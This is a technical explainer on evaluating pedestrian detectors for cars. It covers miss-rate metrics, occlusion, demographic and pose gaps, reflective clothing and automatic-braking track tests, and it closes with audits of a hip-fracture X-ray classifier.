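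Counting every person equally makes sense if the aim is to find as many people as possible, and it gives the most stable score because it uses all the data. Mean average precision instead averages over classes, so that common ones such as cars don't dominate the score. In nuScenes, this gives pedestrians and traffic cones equal weight, as two of ten classes, so a detector that loses 10 points of average precision on pedestrians and gains 10 on traffic cones has the same mean as before.

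An evaluator should ask for the number of people in each group and the number missed, because anyone can use those figures to estimate the overall miss rate on a different street. At a given moment, 5 percent of pedestrians might be occluded in a quiet suburb, and half might be occluded beside a row of parked vans. With the miss rates in the first example, the overall miss rate beside the vans would be 10.5 percent.

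### Single frames and familiar streets

Caltech's standard test set contains one frame from each second of video. This saves labeling nearly identical pictures and lets researchers compare detectors that work on still images, but it doesn't show how long a detector keeps missing the same person. Suppose 100 people are each in view for two seconds, or 60 frames, and a detector misses 5 percent of the boxes. It might miss each person in three scattered frames, which would hardly matter to software that follows people from frame to frame. Or, with the same miss rate, it might miss five people in all 60 frames, and the car would never react to them.

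Single-frame scores can make a car's behavior look better or worse than it will be. With labeled video, evaluators can report the share of people the detector never found and how far away the others were when it first found them.

Caltech's training and test frames come from different recordings, but the same car filmed both in the same city. Recording and labeling a second city is expensive. Keeping the camera and labeling rules the same also allows a clean comparison of two detectors, but it gives little idea of how they will do on other streets.

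Khan and colleagues tested this by training LSFM on one dataset and scoring it on another. The table gives log-average miss rates on Caltech's reasonable subset. EuroCity Persons is a dataset from 31 European cities, and Pedestron is an older detector.

| Training data | LSFM (%) | Pedestron (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech only | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| EuroCity Persons, then Caltech | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| CityPersons only | 11.7 | 8.8 |
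| EuroCity Persons only | 13.1 | 8.1 |

LSFM was better when its training included Caltech, and Pedestron was better when it did not. When LSFM was not trained on Caltech, its score was 13 to 15 times the experts' 0.88 percent, a gap as large as the one Zhang and colleagues found in 2016. Part of the gap may come from differences in how the datasets' annotators drew boxes, and someone deploying a detector would normally train it on local data first. But a company that wants to drive in a new city cannot assume that a score from the old city will hold there.

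The drop can be larger outside Europe and the United States. Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026), in *Occlusion for Free*, labeled 350 street scenes in Lagos, Nigeria, and tested a detector trained on KITTI, a driving benchmark recorded in Germany. Its average precision was 88.1 on KITTI and 44.8 in Lagos. The same kind of detector trained on CityPersons reached 73.6 on the Lagos frames. The training sets differ in size, crowding, camera and labeling rules, and the test can't separate the effects of these differences, but it shows that the choice of training data can matter more than most differences between detectors in a results table.

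### Splitting the score by kind of error

Feifel and colleagues propose scoring each kind of miss separately. They use the CityPersons validation set, whose images also have a label for every pixel. The label gives the pixel's class, such as road, car or person, and identifies which person a pixel belongs to if it is on one. These labels show what is hidden, and by what, better than two boxes can.

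They sort the labeled people in two steps. The first step measures the share of a person's box that the person's own pixels fill, and treats anyone below 60 percent as possibly occluded. The second looks at what fills the rest of the box:

| Category | Meaning | People |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental occlusion | Cars, signs, plants or other objects hide the person, or the image's edge cuts the person off | 364 |
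| Crowd occlusion | Other pedestrians hide the person | 438 |
| Ambiguous occlusion | Both | 130 |
| Foreground | Clearly visible and at least 190 pixels high | 348 |
| Background | Clearly visible and less than 190 pixels high | 1,269 |

The 190-pixel limit comes from the braking formula, which gives a distance of 22 meters for a car at 30 km/h. At that distance, a person 1.7 meters tall is about 190 pixels high in these images. Anyone in the foreground is so close that the car must react at once.

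The score for a category uses the miss rate among its own people:

$$\text{MR}_P(c) = \frac{\text{people in category } P \text{ missed at threshold } c}{\text{all people in category } P}$$

The software then averages this over nine thresholds, as in the log-average miss rate. A false alarm doesn't belong to any category of people, so the thresholds still depend on the false alarms in the whole image.

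Feifel and colleagues also sort false alarms into three types. In a scale error, the box is centered on a real person but is the wrong size. In a localization error, the box overlaps a real person but not closely enough to match. All other false alarms are ghost detections, boxes with no pedestrian near them. A ghost detection in an empty lane could make a car brake unnecessarily, while a second box around a real pedestrian would not. A second version of the score therefore uses only ghost detections to set the nine thresholds.

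They trained four detector designs 11 times each, with different random starting values. These are the average scores, in percent, where lower is better:

| Design | Reasonable subset | Background | Foreground | Foreground, ghosts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 1.6 |
| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 4.7 | 2.8 |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 2.2 |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

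Scores on the reasonable subset are almost the same as those on the background, where most of the visible people are. The order changes in the foreground. FPN-ResNet-50 is the worst of the four on the usual score, but it comes second in the foreground when only ghosts count as false alarms. Its 95 percent confidence interval (1.2 to 2.5) overlaps the leader's. MDLA-UP-34 is second on the usual score and last in the foreground (2.5 to 3.1). A team choosing between these two by the standard benchmark would have picked the one that does worse on people close to the car.

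The method can also be used to set the confidence threshold. For each detector, Feifel and colleagues find the highest threshold at which it misses the fewest people in the foreground, then count its ghost detections there. Of the 44 detectors, 37 could find all 348 foreground pedestrians, and the other seven each missed one even at a threshold of 0.01. The best detector by this measure, one of the FPN-ResNet-50 group, produced 0.48 ghosts per image. The thresholds varied widely between detectors of the same design, so a value that works for one training run may not work for the next.

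Missed people and false detections per image are easier to relate to driving than an average over nine thresholds. But 348 people are too few to show that a detector will never miss anyone nearby, and Feifel and colleagues chose each threshold on the same images they tested it on.

The results cover only the foreground and background categories, which consist of clearly visible people. Feifel and colleagues count 932 people in the occlusion categories, more than a third of the total, but do not report how often the detectors miss them. A child who steps out from behind a van 10 meters away would be in one of those categories.

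Second, the method judges distance by height in pixels. A child 1.2 meters tall reaches 190 pixels only within about 15.5 meters, so a fully visible child 20 meters away is sorted into the background even though the car needs 22 meters to stop. Feifel and colleagues expect that depth measurements would improve the sorting. The pixel limit also depends on speed, and at 55 km/h the formula's stopping distance of 53 meters would correspond to about 79 pixels in these images.

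Both gaps are easy to close if the test data include laser scans. An evaluator can use the scans to measure each person's distance, count everyone within the stopping distance as foreground, and report results for visible and occluded people separately. The same approach works for other properties. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), for example, examines how pose and hidden body parts affect miss rates.

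### How well detectors find hidden people

The next table lists some of the lowest published scores for occluded pedestrians, with each detector's score on the reasonable subset for comparison. All scores are log-average miss rates in percent. The LSFM results are from 2023 and the FeatComp++ results are from 2024.

| Benchmark | Detector | Reasonable | Heavily occluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech | LSFM | 1.0 | 19.5 |
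| Caltech | FeatComp++ | 2.75 | 24.55 |
| CityPersons, validation | LSFM | 6.7 | 23.5 |
| CityPersons, validation | FeatComp++ | 7.6 | 31.8 |
| EuroCity Persons, validation | LSFM | 4.1 | 20.9 |
| TJU traffic scenes | LSFM | 18.7 | 56.2 |

In the first five rows, LSFM and FeatComp++ were first trained on other pedestrian data, except for FeatComp++ on CityPersons, so that row is a less even comparison. The last benchmark, a Chinese dataset, includes night pictures. The reasonable subset of EuroCity Persons has slightly different limits, with a minimum height of 40 pixels and 60 percent visibility.

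On every benchmark, the score for heavily occluded people is at least three times the score for the reasonable subset, and on Caltech it is about 9 to 20 times as high. The ratio is largest where the reasonable score is lowest. Detectors have improved on both groups. Khan and colleagues list AR-Ped, a detector from 2019, at 4.4 percent on Caltech's reasonable subset and 48.8 percent on heavily occluded people, and LSFM at 1.0 and 19.5 percent.

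FeatComp++ closes some of the gap. It compares each possible pedestrian with fully visible ones to find which parts are hidden, then reconstructs the missing part of the network's internal description. Adding this step to five different detectors lowered their heavy-occlusion scores on CityPersons by 2.9 to 6.8 points (lower is better) and their scores on the "reasonable" subset by about a tenth.

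Plain miss rates are easier to interpret, and Onyenweaku and colleagues report some for KITTI. YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, missed 3 percent of fully visible pedestrians and 27 percent of largely occluded ones. They also tried three common remedies: adding estimated depth, hiding parts of people in the training images, and adding a network component meant to focus on visible parts. Hiding parts of people raised average precision on KITTI's hard cases by 4.1 points but did not help on CityPersons. None of the three improved detection outside the training data in the setups they tried, though they tested two of the methods with only one training run each.

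Many datasets have boxes but no occlusion labels. Onyenweaku and colleagues describe a way to identify partly hidden people by comparing two estimates of distance. The first comes from the height of the person's box, which barely changes when something covers the legs, as long as the box spans the whole body. The second is the distance to the nearest surface inside the box, taken from a network that estimates the depth of every pixel. If a parked car hides part of a person, that surface is the car. For one occluded pedestrian, the box height implied a distance of 20.8 meters and the depth network gave 13.6.

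Multiplying the smallest depth in a person's bounding box by the box's height gives a number that is lower for occluded people, without requiring the camera's focal length or the person's height. On KITTI, using the annotators' boxes, a heavily occluded pedestrian had a lower number than a fully visible one in 89 percent of pairs. On simulated scenes, the figure for occluded people was 82 percent. The method is weaker for partial occlusion. It also assumes the depth network has no constant offset, such as placing everything 2 meters too far away. An evaluator can check for an offset without occlusion labels, because it makes the number rise or fall with distance among fully visible people.

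## Knowing which people and conditions detectors miss

Pedestrian detectors miss children far more often than adults, and they miss everyone more often at night or when something hides their legs. Some researchers have measured this by running publicly available detectors on thousands of labeled street images. Others have driven production cars toward a mannequin on a test track, or compared the crash records of cars with and without automatic braking. The image studies give precise miss rates, but for detectors that may not be in any car. The track tests use cars that people drive, but repeat each test only a few times.

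### Children in plain view

*Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four street-scene datasets, three European and one American. Two annotators marked pedestrians as children or adults, and an arbitrator settled disagreements. The labels cover only people at least 50 pixels high with little or no occlusion, a total of 591 children and 19,524 adults.

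All eight detectors missed children more often than adults. On average, they missed 43.9 percent of the children and 23.8 percent of the adults. Faster R-CNN, one of the two best at finding adults, missed 5.2 percent of the adults and 26.1 percent of the children. Its overall miss rate was about 5.9 percent, because children made up only 3 percent of the people in the images.

Four of the detectors were general object detectors, and four were designed for pedestrians. The general detectors missed 9 percent of adults on average, and the pedestrian detectors missed 38 percent. Li and colleagues did not set all eight to raise the same number of false alarms, so we can't tell from these rates which detectors are better. The comparison between children and adults is fairer, because each detector ran at the same setting for both.

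The small number of children in the test images does not explain the gap, which stayed about the same when Li and colleagues randomly discarded up to 80 percent of the adults. Small numbers matter more when an evaluator splits the data further. The average gap was 21.6 points in rain and 21.3 points in dry weather, but in rain it was no longer statistically significant for three of the four specialized detectors. Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce the bias, but the rainy images include only about 20 children, too few to confirm anything but a very large gap.

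### Sex, skin tone and darkness

The next table gives the average miss rates of the same eight detectors by day and by night, in percent.

| Group | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8 | 37.7 |
| Children | 41.3 | 63.2 |
| Men | 17.2 | 33.2 |
| Women | 17.3 | 36.6 |
| Lighter-skinned people | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| Darker-skinned people | 27.2 | 44.0 |

Darkness raised every group's miss rate by 16 to 22 points, as large as the gap between children and adults. The night figure for children comes from only about 70 children. Faster R-CNN missed 34 percent of them, plus or minus 11 points, compared with 25 percent in daylight, so it may not have done any worse with children at night. The gap between children and adults at night is much clearer, since Faster R-CNN missed only 7 percent of the adults.

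The detectors missed men and women at almost the same rate by day. At night all eight detectors missed women more often, and the difference was statistically significant for six of them. The average gap was 3.4 percentage points. Li and colleagues did not establish the cause.

Skin-tone labels were available only for the US images, which show 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people. On average, the detectors missed lighter-skinned people more often, by 0.4 percentage points over day and night together and by 3.2 points at night, but neither difference is statistically significant. The night images include only about 120 darker-skinned people, so for a detector that misses about half of everyone, the night difference would have to exceed roughly ten points to be significant.

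By contrast, an earlier study by Wilson and colleagues, of two detectors on a single dataset, found precision 2.8 percent lower for darker-skinned people in low light, according to *Beyond Overall Accuracy*. Together, the two results do not establish a gap in either direction. An evaluator should measure any gap on images from the streets where the car will drive, with enough people of each skin tone at night.

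### Side views and hidden legs

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* covers 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities, almost ten times as many as Li and colleagues labeled. For each pedestrian taller than 60 pixels, annotators had marked 17 points on the body, such as the ankles, wrists and ears, and noted whether each was hidden. Software used these points to work out whether a person's legs were together and straight, and whether an elbow was bent. The annotations also gave the direction each person faced.

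The researchers tested five pedestrian detectors and three versions of YOLOv12, a general object detector from 2025. The table gives the difference in miss rate between pairs of groups, averaged over the eight detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.25. The average miss rate for all pedestrians was 22.5 percent.

| Missed more often | Compared with | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Legs straight and together | Legs apart or a knee bent | 6.8 |
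| Both arms fairly straight | An elbow bent | 4.9 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from behind | 6.3 |
| Seen from the side | Seen from the front | 3.0 |
| An ankle, knee or hip hidden | The same joint visible | 21.1 |
| A wrist, elbow or shoulder hidden | The same joint visible | 12.2 |
| An eye, an ear or the nose hidden | The same part visible | 4.7 |

With so many people, even trivial differences would be statistically significant. The researchers therefore also report Cohen's *h*, which measures the size of a gap between two miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ regardless of how many people they cover:

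$$h = 2\left(\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - \arcsin\sqrt{p_2}\right)$$

Miss rates of 2 and 8 percent give an *h* of 0.29, while rates of 50 and 56 percent give 0.12, so a six-point gap produces a larger *h* when misses are rare. The average *h* is between 0.07 and 0.16 for the pose differences, which is small, and between 0.43 and 0.55 for hidden ankles, knees and hips.

Hidden legs are therefore the more urgent case to test, and the Los Angeles video showed how common they are. But the 21 points can't be attributed to a single joint, because a parked car that hides someone's knees usually hides the ankles too, and often the hips.

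The small difference for the head does not show that a detector can find someone whose head is behind a sign. A body part counts as hidden even when the person's own body covers it, so everyone facing away from the camera has a hidden nose. Detectors missed these people least often.

People seen from the side are often crossing the road, so the smaller gap for side views matters more than its size suggests. People standing with their legs together may be waiting at the curb, and the vehicle needs to detect them before they step out. A child walking out between two vans combines a side view with hidden legs, but the researchers do not report miss rates for such combinations.

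Better detectors had smaller gaps. Cascade R-CNN missed 5.6 percent of all pedestrians at this threshold, and its miss rate was 6.4 points higher when a person's left ankle was hidden than when it was visible. The largest YOLOv12 missed 18.9 percent of all pedestrians and had a gap of 32.9 points. Extra training on CityPersons cut the gap for a smaller YOLOv12 from 32.7 to 20.9 points, although its overall miss rate at this threshold rose from 19.8 to 22.9 percent.

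### Wheelchairs, walkers and canes

Driving datasets contain few people with mobility aids, so two research groups have built datasets of their own.

Sharma, Hade and Tian (2022) collected 2,000 freely available photographs for *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* and labeled the people in them as children, elderly, disabled or "non-vulnerable". Anyone with a wheelchair, walker, mobility scooter, crutches or cane counted as disabled. The researchers trained five detectors on the photographs and scored them with average precision, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. YOLOX, the best detector by this measure, scored 68.0 on disabled people, 56.4 on children, 52.4 on the elderly and 47.8 on everyone else.

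Across all five detectors, the average score was 41.4 for the elderly and 52.6 for children. The low score for the elderly mostly reflects how people were classified, not a failure to find them. One of the researchers decided who looked 50 or older, and two of the detectors often labeled elderly people as non-vulnerable. More worrying, the detectors often returned no box at all in photographs with dark backgrounds, whatever the person's category.

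For *PMMA*, Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) filmed graduate students using wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montreal parking lot, and labeled more than 28,000 frames. They trained seven detectors to tell nine categories apart. At the usual IoU threshold of 0.5, average precision ranged from 63 to 89 on people propelling their own wheelchairs, 52 to 66 on pedestrians without an aid, and 11 to 27 on people with canes.

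A cane is thin and easily lost in the image, and the detectors often confused cane users with other pedestrians. Like labeling a child as an adult, this is a milder error than a miss, though a planner might overestimate how fast the person will cross. To learn how many cane users a detector misses, an evaluator can merge all the categories of people and count the cane users for whom the detector returned no box.

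Both studies trained detectors on people with mobility aids, so they show what a detector can learn rather than what an existing one misses. The conditions in Montreal were also easy. The test frames came from the same day and parking lot as the training frames, and the students shared three wheelchairs, so a detector may partly have learned to recognize those three. The camera stood on a pole 4 meters high, well above the height of a camera on a car. A better test would use footage shot from a car, with different wheelchairs and on streets that were not in the training data.

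### Reflective clothing at night

Road workers wear reflective strips so that drivers will notice them in the dark. *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) reports how three small SUVs from 2023 reacted to such clothing. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not reacted. Kidd and Spivey ran the tests at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group that car insurers fund. The cars approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h while an adult mannequin crossed in front of them.

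The mannequin wore black clothing, white clothing, black pants with a reflective jacket, or black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, where they help drivers recognize a walking person's movement. The researchers also tested three levels of crosswalk lighting: none, 10 lux and 20 lux, the level US federal guidance recommends. In 167 runs, the Honda CR-V hit the mannequin 84 percent of the time, the Mazda CX-5 88 percent and the Subaru Forester 2 percent.

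The figures below, from IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), show the percentage by which the two worse cars cut their speed before impact with their low beams on. A figure of 100 would mean the car avoided the mannequin every time.

| Car | Road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
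| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9 | 0 | 0 | 95 |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39 | 0 | 0 | 62 |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30 | 53 | 0 | 38 |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31 | 58 | 0 | 33 |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84 | 62 | 0 | 32 |

Neither the CR-V nor the CX-5 braked for the mannequin in strips. The CR-V did not brake for any clothing on an unlit road, so its result there shows little about the effect of strips. The CX-5 gives clearer evidence at 20 lux, where it slowed by 84 percent for black clothing but did not slow for the same clothing with strips. The Forester stopped in time in every run except one, in which the mannequin wore strips and the car slowed by 82 percent.

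Each figure in the table averages only about four runs, and some of the results are erratic. The CR-V, for example, did better with white clothing at 10 lux than at 20. Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests, and they tested only three cars, which cannot represent the market. They also put the strips on black clothing, but road workers usually wear them on fluorescent orange or yellow.

AAA, a US motoring club, used clothing closer to what road workers wear in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). It dressed an adult mannequin in a fluorescent shirt and pants with reflective material. Each of four cars drove toward the mannequin at 40 km/h as it crossed an unlit track, and AAA repeated the runs with ordinary clothing. It had tested older versions of the same four models in 2019. The table shows the number of night runs in which each car avoided the mannequin.

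| Car | 2019 test, ordinary clothing | 2025 test, ordinary clothing | 2025 test, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord | 0 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 0 of 16 | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Cars have improved since 2019, when none of the four reacted to the mannequin at night. The Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five night runs with the mannequin in high-visibility clothing, but by day it avoided the mannequin every time in either outfit. In the totals, though, the clothing seems to make little difference.

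With only five runs per car, chance can affect the results a lot. A car that fails 45 percent of the time has a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all five. The Accord's result is more believable because the CR-V also failed to react to reflective clothing in a separate study, but the two Hondas may not use the same system.

The distance at which a car starts to brake gives more information than whether it hit the mannequin, because it can show that the car is close to failing before it hits anything. By day, with the mannequin in ordinary clothing, the Accord started braking 11.2 to 11.7 meters away. At night, in the three runs in which it braked, it started 5.9 to 9.9 meters away.

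### Dark roads and crash records

According to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022), cars with pedestrian braking had 27 percent fewer pedestrian crashes than the same models without it. The institute's Jessica Cicchino studied nearly 1,500 police-reported crashes involving cars from the 2017 to 2020 model years. In the roughly 650 crashes with detailed information, the systems cut the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32 percent in daylight and by 33 percent on lit roads at dawn, dusk and night, but made no difference on unlit roads at night.

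Cicchino's paper, *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, compared pedestrian crashes per insured year for cars with and without the braking system. It also compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system cannot affect, which helps correct for differences in how much and where people drive. Only some of the 650 crashes happened on unlit roads, so the study could have missed a small benefit there.

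AAA's rise from 0 to 60 percent is consistent with this result, because the crashes Cicchino studied involved cars from about the time of AAA's 2019 test, in which none of the cars reacted at night. The 60 percent is the share of runs in which four newer cars avoided one adult mannequin at one speed on a dry track. Only crash records for newer cars can show how much the improvement helps on real roads.

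In 2022, IIHS began rating how well cars brake for pedestrians at night. *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (IIHS, 2022) reports that 4 of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half earned a basic score or no credit. IIHS tightened the pedestrian crash avoidance requirement for its top overall award for 2026 and reported 45 winners. But in tests published in October 2026 (IIHS, 2026), marginal and poor ratings were common among cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups, although two electric delivery vans earned good ratings for avoiding pedestrians.

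A good rating applies only to the conditions tested. The CR-V had earned "advanced", the second-highest rating, in the institute's earlier night test, where the mannequins wore black shirts and blue pants. Kidd and Spivey warn that standard mannequins may encourage manufacturers to design systems too narrowly, and suggest testing organizations vary the clothing.

### From research detectors to cars

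*Beyond Overall Accuracy* and the studies by Li and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues tested research detectors that work on single camera images. Manufacturers train their own detectors on their own data, combine several frames, and often add radar, so the 20-point gap for children cannot be applied to any particular car. But the gap appeared in all eight detectors, which vary in design, so an evaluator should assume that a car's detector may have it too until tests show otherwise.

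The track tests support firmer claims about particular products. The 2023 CX-5 did not brake for a mannequin wearing reflective strips under the conditions Kidd and Spivey tested. The cause is less certain, because the system may have missed the mannequin or detected it with too little confidence to brake. Finding out would require the detector's output, which the manufacturer has but outside testers usually do not.

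Neither 2025 track study used a child mannequin or a wheelchair, and none of the image studies compared people with and without reflective clothing. These studies tested no detector newer than YOLOv12 and no multimodal language model. Someone evaluating a newer system can use the results to choose test cases, but will need to measure that system's miss rates.

### Telling the causes apart

Detectors can miss one group of people more often than another for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy. One is that the person covers few pixels, as a child does compared with an adult at the same distance. Li and colleagues found that both children and undetected people tend to have small bounding boxes. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because they did not compare children and adults of equal height in the image. An evaluator could match each child with an adult of the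 same height in pixels, such as a 1.2-meter child 20 meters away and a 1.8-meter adult 30 meters away. If the gap in miss rates disappears, a sharper camera would help more than extra pictures of children.

People's size in the image does not explain the gaps for pose. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* repeats its comparisons using only people taller than 110 pixels, and the average gaps for legs, arms and orientation change by less than 1.5 points.

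Some gaps may come from too few training examples, as with the rare classes that Ma and colleagues studied. Once researchers supplied examples of wheelchair users, detectors scored better on them than on other pedestrians, so wheelchair users are not inherently hard to detect. Retraining with more examples and checking the same slice again tests this cause directly.

Common cases can be harder for detectors than rare ones. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, three-quarters of the people had fairly straight arms, yet the detectors missed them more often than people with bent elbows. A bent elbow may make a person's outline more distinctive. If so, adding more training pictures of people with straight arms might not help much.

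An unfamiliar outline probably caused the failures with reflective strips. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have treated bright strips on black clothing as separate pieces rather than a complete human figure. The mannequin's size, its path and the lighting were the same as in the runs with plain black clothing, so the strips were the only planned difference. Evaluators can test umbrellas, large bags or costumes the same way, changing one item at a time.

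Darkness can also limit what a camera records. On an unlit road, with the mannequin in black, switching from low to high beams raised the CR-V's average speed reduction from 0 to 40 percent and the CX-5's from 30 to 68 percent. If brighter headlights fix a failure, the detector can recognize the person but needs a better image.

Radar does not depend on light, but adding it to cameras does not reliably improve detection in the dark. In the 2022 report, IIHS also tested eight small SUVs by day and in the dark. The one car that used only radar performed the same in both conditions, but it was the worst of the eight by day. The two best cars in the dark combined cameras with radar, but three others with the same combination did about as well as the two that used only cameras.

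One of those two was a 2019 Forester. The 2023 Forester probably had no radar either. If so, its near-perfect record shows that cameras can be enough at 40 km/h, even for a person in black on an unlit road. Higher speeds are a harder test because stopping distances are longer. Neither 2025 track study included speeds above 40 km/h, and Cicchino found no reduction in pedestrian crashes on roads with speed limits of 50 mph (80 km/h) or more.

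## Searching for failure groups nobody listed

Annotators had to mark children, hidden ankles and wheelchairs before anyone could measure how often detectors miss them. Detectors may also fail on groups that nobody has thought to mark. Researchers in medical imaging have published searches for such groups, and one of the most thorough examined a classifier that beat radiologists at finding hip fractures.

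### Five radiologists and 400 hips

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) tested a classifier that scores an X-ray of one hip from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning a fracture is more likely. It was trained on 45,786 hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, 11 percent of which showed a fracture.

For the comparison with doctors, the researchers randomly chose 200 X-rays with a fracture and 200 without, all from emergency patients at the same hospital whose images were not in the training data. They established the right answers from X-ray reports, later scans, surgical records and at least six months of follow-up.

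Five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, read all 400 images on diagnostic monitors. They knew only that each patient had come to an emergency department. They rated each image as a definite fracture, a likely fracture, a likely non-fracture or no fracture. Both "likely" ratings meant the patient needed further scans. The main analysis counted only "definite fracture" as finding a fracture, because the researchers wanted to know whether the model could spare patients those scans.

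The main metric was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen fractured hip gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfractured one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| | Model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.994 | 0.969 (five radiologists combined) |
| Fractures missed, out of 200 | 9 | 11 (best result of any doctor) |
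| False alarms, out of 200 | 1 | 5 (best result of any doctor) |

The size of the model's lead depends on how the study treats unsure answers, which is one thing to check in any comparison with humans. When "likely fracture" also counted as finding a fracture, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985 (95 percent confidence interval 0.958 to 1.000). The model was at least as good as the radiologists on these images, but its advantage may be small.

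### The same threshold at Stanford

The researchers then tested the model, without retraining it, on 81 hips from Stanford University Medical Center, 40 of them fractured. The AUC was 0.980, close to the Adelaide result. But at the 0.62 threshold chosen in Adelaide, the model missed 10 of the 40 fractures. Its miss rate rose from 4.5 to 25 percent, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered too high for clinical use.

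The AUC barely changed because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score is lower at a new hospital, fractures can still rank above healthy hips even though many fractures fall below the threshold. The researchers found that a threshold of 0.0001 would have cut the miss rate to about 3 percent, with false alarms on 5 of the 41 healthy hips. They chose that value on the same 81 images, so it would need testing on others. In the version of the study in the thesis *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (2021), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say they have no reasonable explanation for the shift.

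Neither test covered hips with metal implants, which made up 27 percent of the Adelaide hips and 65 of the 146 hips that the researchers first selected at Stanford. The system identifies these hips and sets them aside, so its scores apply only to patients without implants.

### What the audit found

The team also audited the model to look for its worst mistakes. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. Auditors first write down what the system is for and how it could fail, then rank the possible failures by severity and frequency. In the hip audit, each scale ran from 1 to 4, and a severity of 4 meant the failure could injure or kill someone. Auditors then look for groups of patients on whom the model does badly.

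They started with groups they could name in advance, and none looked alarming. The model's AUC was at least 0.988 for both sexes and every age group. A radiologist had also listed fracture types and labeled the images by type. The lowest AUC was 0.964, on nine subtle fractures, where the radiologists scored 0.982.

Next, a radiologist reviewed the model's ten errors and noticed that several of the hips had abnormal bone. The team went back through the 400 images and found six such cases. The patients had either severe deformities of the femoral head (the ball of the hip joint) or Paget's disease, which makes bone coarse and misshapen. The model was wrong on three of the six, with two missed fractures and one false alarm, while its overall error rate was 2.5 percent. Six cases are too few to estimate the error rate for this group precisely, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from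 12 to 88 percent.

Another missed fracture was obvious because the broken parts of the bone had moved well out of line. Heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the model suggest why it may have missed the fracture. The model tended to focus on the inner edge of the femoral neck, the narrow part below the ball. Radiologists look there too, because a healthy hip shows a smooth curve, called Shenton's line, that a fracture often breaks. The heat maps often did not highlight the outer edge, even when the break there was plain. In the missed case, the displaced pieces happened to form a curve that looked intact. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues caution that one error proves little and that heat maps can mislead.

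A radiologist would be unlikely to make this mistake. According to Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 60 to 70 percent of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception. The sign is faint, or the reader doesn't search the whole image, or stops after finding one problem. But a large displacement is easy to see, and a radiologist who recognizes Paget's disease can allow for it when looking for a fracture. The model's search isn't affected by fatigue, but it can give only two answers and was probably trained on few images of diseased hips.

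The obvious miss also shows that a slice can have a perfect AUC and still contain a dangerous error. The model's AUC was 1.000 on both moderately and severely displaced fractures, versus the radiologists' 0.990 and 0.946. The missed fracture could have ranked above nearly all the healthy hips and still fallen below the threshold for flagging a fracture. Evaluators should also count the misses in each slice at the threshold in use.

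In the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems*, Oakden-Rayner said these risks "were only detected via audit". The proposed remedies were to set a separate threshold at each hospital and to stop using the model on deformed hips if more cases confirmed the problem.

### Three ways to look for a hidden group

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) use the term "hidden stratification" for unlabeled groups within a class that can affect a model's performance. For example, the label "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumor that look different. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, they found performance gaps of up to 20 percent on clinically important groups.

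The paper describes three ways to find such groups. In schema completion, an expert lists the groups that matter and labels the test images by group. In error auditing, an expert studies the model's mistakes and looks for a pattern, as in the hip audit. In algorithmic measurement, software sorts the cases into groups and compares their error rates. The table shows examples the researchers found with the first two methods.

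| Task | Score on all cases | Score on a weak group |
|---|---|---|
| Hip fractures, share found | 98.1% | 90.0% (subtle fractures) |
| Abnormal limb X-rays, AUC | 0.91 | 0.76 (degenerative joint disease) |
| Collapsed lung, AUC | 0.87 | 0.77 (no chest drain) |

The hip figures come from an earlier test of the Adelaide model on 643 fractures. The expert's list also showed that the model did worse on fractures through the neck of the femur, finding 91.1 percent of them. These made up 13 percent of the fractures but about seven of the twelve misses.

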